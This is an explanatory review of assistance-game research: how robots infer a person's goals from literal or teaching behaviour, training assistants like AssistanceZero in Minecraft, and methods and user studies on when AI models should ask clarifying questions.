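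If the grass is off limits, everyone takes the pavement. If it isn't, a literal person picks either route with probability ½, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is fine. Suppose the two possibilities start out equally likely and the person takes the pavement. The literal robot's belief that the grass is off limits becomes

(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × ½) = 2/3

The pragmatic robot reasons that a person who could have used the grass would have done so, and its belief becomes 1. If the person is literal and happened to choose the pavement, the robot is certain of something false, and watching them take the pavement again won't change its belief. A literal robot watching a pedagogic person makes a milder error. It is only two-thirds sure of something it could have been certain of.

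That difference in confidence affects what the robot does next. Suppose crossing the grass earns the pair 6 points if it is acceptable and loses 6 if it isn't, going round earns nothing, and the robot can ask first at a cost of 1 point. After seeing the person take the pavement, the literal robot asks, because there is still a one-in-three chance of gaining 6 points. The pragmatic robot sees no reason to ask and goes round. The average scores are:

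| | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| Literal person | 1.50 | 2.25 |

### The worse mistake

Milli and Dragan prove that the scores come in this order in every game where the two players share a payoff. Write U(H, R) for the payoff of a human policy H and a robot policy R. H₀ and R₀ are the literal human and robot, H₁ is the pedagogic human and R₁ the pragmatic robot, which Milli and Dragan call pedagogic. Then

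U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof has one step for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so no other robot, including R₀, does better with a pedagogic human.
2. H₁ is an improvement on H₀ when the robot is R₀, so teaching a literal robot does no harm.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ can't do better with a literal human.

The proof requires the robot to respond perfectly to the human it assumes it is working with. The human can teach badly, as long as they do at least as well by teaching as by not teaching.

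So a pragmatic robot with a literal human is the worst of the four combinations, and a designer who wants the best worst case should build a literal robot. A pragmatic robot can still do better on average. With the scores in the table, it scores half a point more than a literal robot with each pedagogic person and three quarters of a point less with each literal one, so it comes out ahead if more than 60% of people are pedagogic. The ranking doesn't show how large the gains and losses are in any particular game, or how many people are pedagogic.

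### Sixty demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on recordings of real people from *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Sixty people from Mechanical Turk moved through small grids towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or lost them 2 points when they stepped on it, so there were eight possible sets of rules. One group earned a bonus only for their own points. The other group also earned a bonus for the points of a learner, another person who would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid. The second group visited more of the safe colours and sometimes walked over safe tiles in loops.

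The robots had to guess which of the eight sets of rules applied. As the theory predicts, the literal robot was significantly more accurate with people who were teaching than the pragmatic robot was with people who weren't. But the literal robot also did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, whom the pragmatic robot was designed for. The pragmatic robot did better when Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulations of its own human model, so the problem was that real teachers differed from the model.

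One difference was that not everyone in the teaching group taught. The literal model fit 30% of the group better than the pedagogic model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. At 90%, the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

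These people were teaching another person and received no response as they taught. Someone who could see a robot misunderstanding them might teach differently. In a small pilot by Malik and colleagues, 12 people did interact with a robot, on a two-step cooking task. The pragmatic robot was only marginally more successful overall (p = 0.08), but it did significantly better when there were five possible recipes, and 10 of the 12 people preferred it.

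The pilot removed the uncertainty that worried Milli and Dragan, so it doesn't contradict them. Malik and colleagues told the participants which robot expected them to teach it. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots anyway, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out wrong recipes as quickly as possible. Each participant played only once with each robot at each number of recipes, and ten of the 12 had a technical background. People who had never thought about how robots learn might not teach so readily.

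### Better prediction, worse inference

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic robot by giving it a more accurate model of people, in which they choose each action partly as a literal human would and partly as a pedagogic one would. This model predicted people's actions far better than a purely literal or purely pedagogic model, but it did not improve the robot's guesses about the rules.

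They explain how this can happen with a numerical example, which fits easily into a kitchen. Suppose a stranger made soup three times, starting twice with an onion and once with oil. They made a pasta bake six times, starting twice with oil and four times with cheese. Two models agree about soup but not about the bake:

| Probability of each first ingredient | Onion | Oil | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
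| Soup, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Bake, model A | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Bake, model B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the stranger's habits exactly, and the nine observed actions are four times as probable under A as under B. To infer the dish, though, the robot needs help only when the stranger starts with oil, since an onion or cheese settles the matter. Starting from even odds, model A leaves soup and the bake equally likely after oil, so the probability it gives to the three correct answers together is (1/2)³ = 1/8. Model B makes the bake twice as likely as soup, which gives 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27, or about 0.15. (Milli and Dragan's paper prints an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the result.)

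Model B does better because its error offsets an error in the robot's starting odds, which were even although the stranger made the bake twice as often as soup. With the right starting odds, model A would also make the bake twice as likely after oil, and no other model could do better on this record. But a designer can't count on the rest of the robot's reasoning being right, so they have to test a human model on the inferences it leads to as well as on its predictions.

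### People who are still finding out what they like

The ladder assumes that people know their goal. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. In its game, a person and a robot spend 50 rounds trying four options with unknown chances of success, such as four unfamiliar pasta sauces. In each round, the person suggests an option, the robot decides which one to use, and only the person sees whether it was good.

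A person who is better at this game alone isn't always easier to help. One simple strategy is to repeat an option after a success and switch to another at random after a failure. Alone, a person who follows it will keep abandoning good sauces after one disappointing meal. But a robot that knows the strategy can tell from each suggestion whether the last round succeeded, and use that to learn which sauce is best. In simulations, such a robot raised the total by 3.75 successes on average compared with the person playing alone. A robot that assumed the person already knew which sauce was best, and occasionally made mistakes, lowered it by 1.97.

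Some wrong models did less harm than others. A robot trained to help a person who usually picks whatever has worked best so far also improved the results of the three other kinds of imperfect learner that Chan and colleagues simulated. These experiments included no human participants, so it isn't clear which model would be safest with a real person.

### A robot that nobody can correct

Milli and Dragan's results favour the literal robot. In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied that a literal robot can leave a person with no way to get what they want. In their game, a person and a robot build a four-block shape, starting from two stacked blocks. A tall shape needs one more block on top and one at the side, while a wide shape needs both at the side. The person places a block and then the robot places the last one. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

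A literal person who wants the wide shape has to place their block at the side. If they want the tall one, they are equally likely to place it at the side or on top. Let b be the robot's initial belief that the person wants the wide shape. After the person places a block at the side, the literal robot's belief is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the same calculation as in the grass example, where b = ½ gave 2/3. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the result an inference ceiling, because the robot's belief can't rise above it however reliably the person acts. If b is below 1/3, the ceiling is below ½. Suppose b = 0.2 and the person wants the wide shape. They place a block at the side, which raises the robot's belief only to 1/3, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If they place their block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall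 shape and puts its block at the side, which also completes the tall shape.

A pragmatic robot avoids this problem. A pedagogic person who wants the tall shape places their block on top, because a block at the side could make the robot think they want the wide one. The pragmatic robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean "wide" and a block on top to mean "tall". In the limit where the person is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain which shape they want after one action, whatever it believed before.

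Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in a class of games they call action-separable. For every goal, the pedagogic person's best actions must differ from their best actions for all other goals. These actions must also let the team score as well as it would if the robot already knew the goal. In these games, the pragmatic robot and the pedagogic human form an optimal pair, so further levels of reasoning about each other are unnecessary, and a simple algorithm finds the pair quickly. The paperclip game is not action-separable, because the person sacrifices 0.02 points to send a signal.

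### What the reply assumes about people

The proof relies on the usual assumption that both players know the robot's initial belief. This assumption matters little with the blocks, because the same actions are informative whatever the robot initially believed. The assumption of near-perfect rationality is harder to satisfy.

The pedagogic person prefers one action to another because a literal robot might respond differently to the two. When b is below 1/3, a literal robot will almost always complete the tall shape, and the more reliably the person expects it to do so, the less their choice matters. At b = 0.2, for example, someone who wants the tall shape gains 0.44 points on average by choosing the top over the side if they expect a rather erratic literal robot (β = 1), but only 0.0025 points if they expect a reliable one (β = 10). In the second case, a person who acts with β = 5 would choose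 almost at random, and a robot that allowed for this would still be only about 20% sure of the wide shape after seeing a block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive this effect and show that the person's reliability has to grow exponentially to make up for it. People may find it obvious without calculating that a block on top means "tall", but the paper tests its method only in simulation.

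The reply must also account for literal people. Suppose b = 0.2 is correct, so one person in five wants the wide shape. The literal robot then averages 1.6 points out of 2, whether or not people teach. The pragmatic robot averages 2 points with pedagogic people but only 1.2 with literal ones, because half of the literal people who want the tall shape place their block at the side and the robot misreads them. The pragmatic robot therefore does better than the literal one only if more than half of people teach, so Milli and Dragan's concern still applies.

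The comparison changes if the robot's initial belief is wrong. Suppose half of all people want the wide shape but the robot still starts at b = 0.2. The literal robot now averages 1 point, and the pragmatic robot averages 1.5 even if nobody teaches. This supports Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's view that responding to people can be valuable even when the robot's model of them is inaccurate. A person who gets the wrong shape from a pragmatic robot can also learn to place the block elsewhere next time, whereas there is nothing to learn with a literal robot that has this belief. But the game makes correction unusually hard, because the person has only one move and can't take a block away, put one somewhere absurd or say "no".

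The method can't create a code from nothing either. In the block game, the task itself links a block on top with the tall shape, but Fisac and colleagues' buttons have no such link. A literal person has no reason to press one button more than the other, so a literal robot learns nothing from either press, and a pedagogic person has no reason to prefer one. Further levels of reasoning add nothing, so the pair needs some other source of meaning, such as the buttons' colours.

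### Learning a code together

In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the human has a new goal in each round and the two players develop a code through practice. The researchers measure success over T rounds against the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight:

assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward actually earned)

With α = 1, the players would have to earn as much as the best pair. The guarantee that they can earn about 63% as much uses α = 1 − 1/e. At that value, their average regret per round approaches zero or less as T grows.

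Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in general, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which is an open question. Suppose the human can send only k different signals and the assistant knows many dishes, each of which suits some of the human's moods. The assistant can respond with at most k different dishes, so the players need the k dishes that together suit the most moods. This is the maximum coverage problem, which is known to be hard. If one repeatedly adds the dish that suits the most remaining moods, each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible set. After k choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best set's value, which is never more than 1/e, so the chosen dishes achieve at least 63% of the best. The limit applies to the worst case in large games. With two dishes and two signals,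 one can try every combination.

To learn the code, the human makes a plan for both players based on all their past goals. The assistant never sees this plan, but for each human action it keeps a separate record of which responses have worked. Whenever the human changes the plan, the assistant has to relearn what some actions mean, so the human should change it rarely and the assistant should adapt quickly.

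This learning is slow. Total regret over T rounds grows as T^(3/4), ignoring smaller factors, so reducing the guaranteed shortfall per round to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. The players can do better if they agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of human actions into complete policies for the assistant. The human can then spell out each new plan instead of waiting for the assistant to discover it. Regret then grows as about √T, so the same improvement takes only 100 times as many rounds. Nobody knows whether players without a prior agreement could learn as fast.

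The assistant needs to know only its own possible actions and the reward after each round, though it can observe that reward only if the person's satisfaction is visible. The human, however, has to know the reward for every combination of actions. The theorem also specifies how the human learns, much as the original solution specified how the human acts.

The goals must also be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if an opponent can choose each new goal after seeing how the players have behaved, then in some games the players fall behind the best fixed pair at a constant rate. Real people aren't opponents, but their wishes do respond to what an assistant does. For example, someone who has been served soup three days in a row may want something else.

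A later theorem might cover a person who learns in their own way, but Loftin and Oliehoek's result on adaptive partners suggests that it would still need some assumption about how they learn. Finding a realistic assumption will require evidence about how people change their behaviour when a machine misunderstands them. The demonstrations that Milli and Dragan used can't provide this evidence, because no machine was responding to the people who gave them.

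## Training an assistant that does not know the goal

An assistance game becomes much simpler if the designer decides in advance how the human will act. Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the best assistant for a fixed human policy is equivalent to a planning problem with one agent. Laidlaw and colleagues built their Minecraft assistant on this result.

### Treating the person as part of the room

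The reduction moves the human into the environment. Suppose the human follows a known policy πᴴ. The robot then faces a world with a visible part, the state s, and a hidden part, the goal θ, which never changes during the game. If the robot takes action aᴿ, the next state s′ has probability

P(s′ | s, θ, aᴿ) = sum over aᴴ of πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) × T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ)

The robot now treats the person's choices as chance events, like whether a pot boils over. It watches those choices, updates its belief about θ and picks the action with the best expected result. This problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the one-player form of the game in the first section. Solving a POMDP exactly is still intractable in general, but researchers have many approximate methods.

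The robot no longer has to guess which of several equilibria its partner has in mind, because the human model πᴴ specifies one. In Fisac and colleagues' example with red and blue buttons, πᴴ specifies that pressing blue means the blue object. Coordination now depends on whether πᴴ matches the code a real person uses. If the person uses the opposite code, the robot will confidently fetch the wrong object.

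The model of the human also determines what the assistant learns to do. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) models a human who does nothing until a certain time and then communicates the whole reward function at once. The assistant can't learn anything by watching this human, so until then it should balance the reward it expects against its ability to serve many possible goals later. In the kitchen, it would clear the worktop and ignore which ingredient the stranger picked up.

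Another limitation of Laidlaw and colleagues' formal model is that the human chooses actions based only on the state and the goal. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's formulation, the best human policy generally also depends on the robot's current belief, because a person who is teaching needs to keep track of what the robot has understood.

### Building from a plan the assistant can't see

In the Minecraft game, a human and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Each position holds one of ten block types, including air. A player can wait, move, place a block or break one, which gives more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. Only the human sees the plan of the house, θ.

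The reward measures progress towards the plan. Let d(s, θ) be the smallest number of blocks that the players would have to place or break to turn the current state into the finished house. Each step earns

reward = d(before, θ) − d(after, θ)

so a correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The plans come from a collection of houses that people designed in Minecraft, and Laidlaw and colleagues kept some of them out of training for the tests.

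The assistant can help without knowing the whole goal. Once the human has outlined the foundation of a house, the assistant can dig out the middle no matter what the rest of the house will look like. It needs much more specific information to place the final decorations.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning built nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly according to the rewards it earns. PPO easily learned to build houses when it was given the plan, but an assistant trained without the plan contributed 0% of the house.

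If a block is correct with probability p, placing it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive only if p is above one half. An untrained assistant is nearly always wrong, so it first learns that placing and breaking blocks loses points. It stops doing either, and then gets little practice at anything better. The reward is also noisy, because it includes the human's successes and mistakes and because even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point.

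Rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself, adding a training signal for correct placement, and using a network without memory together raised its contribution to 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks could be dangerous, because it might gain by keeping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself. The assistant also no longer shares the human's reward, which was the point of the assistance game.

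### Four predictions and a search

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know the rewards and what happens after each move, and here both depend on the hidden plan. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore gave the network, which remembers the episode so far, four outputs:

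- a probability for each action the assistant might take;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come;
- a probability for each block type at every position in the finished house;
- a probability for each action the human might take next.

During training, the assistant uses these outputs to look ahead before each move:

1. Pick an assistant action that looks valuable or that the search has rarely tried.
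2. Draw a human action from the predicted probabilities.
3. Work out the resulting state, and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted plan.
4. Repeat until the search reaches a new situation, estimate the remaining reward there, and use it to update the value of every action on the way.

For example, if the network gives stone a 70% chance at some position, placing stone there is worth about 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. Because the network predicts the plan position by position, the search does not have to list 10⁴⁰⁰ houses.

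After each batch of play, training adjusts the network's first output to match the actions the search preferred, the second to match the rewards that followed, the third to match the true house plan, and the fourth to match the human's actual moves. Because the training program has the plan, it can correct the network's guesses about the house directly, even when the assistant has built nothing.

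Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants over 1,000 episodes with a simulated human that imitated recorded play:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with all the improvements | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The trained network did just as well without the search, contributing 27.3%, so the search matters mainly in training. The network also needs memory. In a separate test, a version without it contributed about −1%, which means its wrong blocks slightly outnumbered its correct ones.

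### Eight simulated builders

All of this depends on πᴴ, so Laidlaw and colleagues built and compared eight versions of it. They had human data from only 18 episodes with five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. The person built alone in half of the episodes and had help from an experienced player in the rest. The helper could not see the plan, and the two could communicate only through their actions.

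Two of the models were trained to build well without using these recordings, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three were clones trained to imitate the solo episodes, the assisted episodes or both. The last three used a method called piKL, which starts from a clone and searches for actions that earn more reward but stay close to what the clone would do. In the table, prediction error is the quantity that behaviour cloning minimises, so lower is better. The last two columns show how much of a house each model finished alone.

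| Human model | Error, person alone | Error, person with helper | Built in 10 minutes | Built in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, solo episodes | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted episodes | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo episodes | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
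| piKL, assisted episodes | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% | 95% |

The two reward-seeking models built much faster than people and predicted them badly. The clones predicted people best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated, as they did for the Hanabi clones. The piKL models predicted people almost as well as the clones and built at close to human speed. One setting controls how closely the piKL models follow the clone, and the researchers chose a middle value. A looser setting made the simulated builder too fast and less accurate, and a tighter one made it too slow.

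Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with the others. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the two reward-seeking models the worst. The clone trained on both kinds of episode was the most accurate predictor but did not produce the best assistant. This fits Milli and Dragan's finding that better predictions of people's actions don't always lead to better inferences about what they want. But the test partners were simulations too, and six of the eight came from the same 18 recordings, so the ranking could partly reflect habits those six share.

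### Sixteen people with a blueprint

Laidlaw and colleagues had 16 people test the assistant trained with the last piKL model. Each person built the same house five times, with the plan available as a transparent overlay in the game. The first time was practice. They then built it once alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with an assistant trained by imitation, and once with an experienced human player, in an order that varied between people. Participants didn't know which assistant they had.

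They rated how helpful each one was on a five-point scale:

| Assistant | Average rating | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by imitation | 1.7 | 1.4–2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7–3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5–4.5 |

People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). Several were impressed by how it handled corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

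The gap between AssistanceZero and the imitation assistant is weaker evidence for assistance games than it seems, because the imitation assistant had very few examples of human help to learn from. It first learned to predict a simulated builder's moves in 10,000 episodes, without seeing the plan. It then learned to copy the human helper from the recorded sessions, but only about nine of those included a helper. Laidlaw and colleagues did put effort into tuning it, searching 540 combinations of training settings. They didn't compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for chatbots, which they considered hard to apply to this game.

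This is still the strongest result from an assistance game on helping strangers. An assistant trained with a model of just five people's play helped 16 people build houses it had never seen.

The game demands little coordination, though. It rewards the human's block and the assistant's block separately, so a correct block earns its point whatever the partner does. Two builders can get in each other's way, but they don't lose everything by failing to pick the same option, and they don't need to share an arbitrary code. The study tested whether an assistant can infer a stranger's goal much more than whether it can adapt to a stranger's conventions.

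It also doesn't compare different human models in tests with people, since all 16 participants worked with an assistant trained with the same one. An assistant trained with the fast, unrealistic PPO builder might have done much worse with them, or only slightly worse. The participants had a fixed plan that someone else had designed, had already built it at least once, and couldn't tell the assistant anything in words.

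### Deciding whether to ask

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the same approach to chatbots. Messages would be the actions, a written description of a task would be the goal, and a language model would play the human. An assistant rewarded only at the end of the conversation would have a reason to ask about anything unclear.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turn conversation into this kind of game. Their method, REVOIR, needs no training. It fixes a model of the user, which reduces the game to a POMDP, and looks one question ahead:

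1. A language model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The scores become a belief.
2. It proposes several questions. For each one, it simulates the answer that a user with each possible meaning would give, and updates the belief.
3. It estimates how good the best response would be after each answer, and subtracts the cost to the user of reading the question and writing the answer.
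4. It asks the best question if this value is higher than the value of responding now. Otherwise it responds.

Suppose the stranger asks the robot to make a white sauce, and the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that they want cow's milk and a 40% chance that they want oat milk. The right sauce earns 10 points and the wrong one earns none. Using cow's milk without asking earns 6 points on average. If asking loses the robot 1 point and always gets a clear answer, it earns 9 points by asking first, so it should ask.

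But if the stranger can stop the robot for a 1-point penalty, starting with cow's milk is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6 points on average, so the robot should start without asking. Earlier methods for deciding when to ask did not account for such corrections.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film versions. The table gives results with a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B. Exchanges are questions plus corrections, and correctness runs from 0 to 1. REVOIR's word budget sets how long messages can be before a penalty applies.

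| Method | Exchanges, no corrections allowed | Correctness | Exchanges, corrections allowed | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.94 | 0.537 | 2.24 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.57 | 0.553 | 3.85 | 0.562 |
| Same system, seeking information only | 9.06 | 0.536 | 10.21 | 0.556 |
| Model told to reason before each step | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
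| Immediate answer | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

The differences in correctness are small, and REVOIR's advantage here is that it takes less of the user's time. When users could correct it, REVOIR's smallest-budget version was about as accurate as the model that simply reasoned, with fewer than half as many exchanges. Larger models that simply reasoned asked too few questions and answered less accurately than REVOIR. GPT-5.4-mini asked hardly any when it had more time to think.

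In a second test, an assistant had to carry out cooking tasks, such as making an omelette, for simulated users with hidden preferences like "use non-dairy milk". With examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 49.5%, about the same as an assistant that always asked.

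### When the user model is wrong

REVOIR's designers had it plan with an imperfect copy of the test user. For the ambiguous questions, its internal user and the test user ran on different language models with different instructions. The designers also made the test user inattentive, so that one reply in five was something like "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR's internal user never did this, but REVOIR was still the most accurate method when it had only one chance to answer. This mismatch was fairly mild, because an inattentive user withholds information but doesn't mislead.

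No real users took part, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues showed recorded conversations to nine people and asked whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The simulated user's verdict matched theirs in 72 of 89 cases. People were satisfied in 74, so a simulator that always accepted the answer would have matched them slightly more often. Of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, people would have accepted ten. Simulated users are often too easy to please, but this one was too strict, which probably made asking questions look more useful than it would be with people.

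### Learning which questions to ask

REVOIR has to simulate many answers before each turn. The alternative is to train a model to ask good questions directly, which requires a way to score them. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, score a question by how much the exchange raises the probability that the model gives to the user's true goal G:

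score = [ log P(G | conversation, question, answer) − log P(G | conversation) ] / length of G

They trained a small model this way to ask questions on behalf of customer service agents in τ-bench. Across five agents, it raised the success rate by an average of 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps per task. In a separate comparison, success rose from 15.4% to 17.8% with this score but fell to 13.2% when a language model judged the quality of the questions instead, evidently because the questions it rated highly weren't the ones that helped.

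All the customers were simulated, and the one used in training had to be strict about revealing its goal. When it revealed the goal in reply to vague questions, the model could earn a high score without learning to ask specific ones.

A question can also be informative without being useful. Asking why the stranger avoids dairy might reveal a lot about them, but the robot would reach for the oat milk whatever the reason. REVOIR would give this question no value, but a score based on information could reward it if the reason were part of the goal. In REVOIR's tests, a version that sought information for its own sake kept asking questions after the answers had stopped improving.

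Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant with a reward closer to what the user gets, then tested it with people. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as a short request. The assistant could question a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only the questions asked. It then wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of hidden details that the description contained.

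Training raised that share from 28% to 78% when the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail. When it couldn't ask anything, the trained and untrained versions recovered about the same share, 14% and 15%, so the training had improved its questions and not its guesses. When the trained assistants could choose how many questions to ask, they usually asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

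In a preregistered study, 76 people each tried to reproduce six photographs with an image generator, using the trained assistant for three and the untrained one for the other three. They wrote a request and then answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15.

| Average per photograph | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
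| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got closer matches in less time, although both the questions and the answers were longer. This is direct evidence that practice with simulated users can teach an assistant to ask real users better questions. It doesn't show that an assistant can learn when to ask, because this one kept asking until the person stopped it. The participants could also see the photograph throughout, so their goal was clear to them. A cook who hasn't decided what to make may find a long, precise question harder to answer. The study also didn't measure whether people were happier with the pictures.

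### What a question does to the person answering it

In the value-of-information calculation, a question helps the assistant learn about the person but takes a little of their time. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that questions also change how people treat the answer.

Each of 180 participants faced three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. For half of the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it responded. Each person received one sound plan and two plans that each broke a stated requirement. The lock, for example, had to be installed within a week, but the assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install it themselves and then recommend an otherwise suitable lock that took two weeks to arrive.

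| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt the assistant understood them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a sound plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |

All these differences were statistically significant. People who had answered questions accepted a faulty plan 60% of the time when the fault was in something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was in something else. They seem to have regarded installation as settled once they had told the assistant how they wanted the lock installed.

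The study can't separate the effect of answering a question from the effect of getting a plan that matches the answer. It also wasn't designed to measure the main benefit that good questions should have in real use, which is fewer faulty plans, because the researchers fixed the number of faulty plans in advance. With these acceptance rates, questions would have to prevent a quarter of faulty plans just to keep the number that people accept from rising (0.75 × 52% = 39%). The participants also had nothing at stake, and someone spending their own money on a lock might check the delivery date.

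These results expose a weakness in planning with a fixed model of the human. REVOIR's simulated user checks answers just as carefully after the assistant asks a question as before, and under REVOIR's assumptions, corrections become less likely only as the assistant's confidence grows. Real people may check less because the assistant asked a question, and they miss many faults even when it doesn't ask.

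This can change what the assistant should do. In the white sauce example, starting immediately was worth 9.6 points because the stranger would always stop the robot if it picked up the wrong milk. Suppose the stranger notices only 61% of the time, as often as people without questions rejected a faulty plan. Starting immediately is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.61 × 9, or about 8.2 points, which is less than the 9 points for asking. The robot should ask about the milk and then check the rest of the recipe itself, because the stranger may be less likely to do so.
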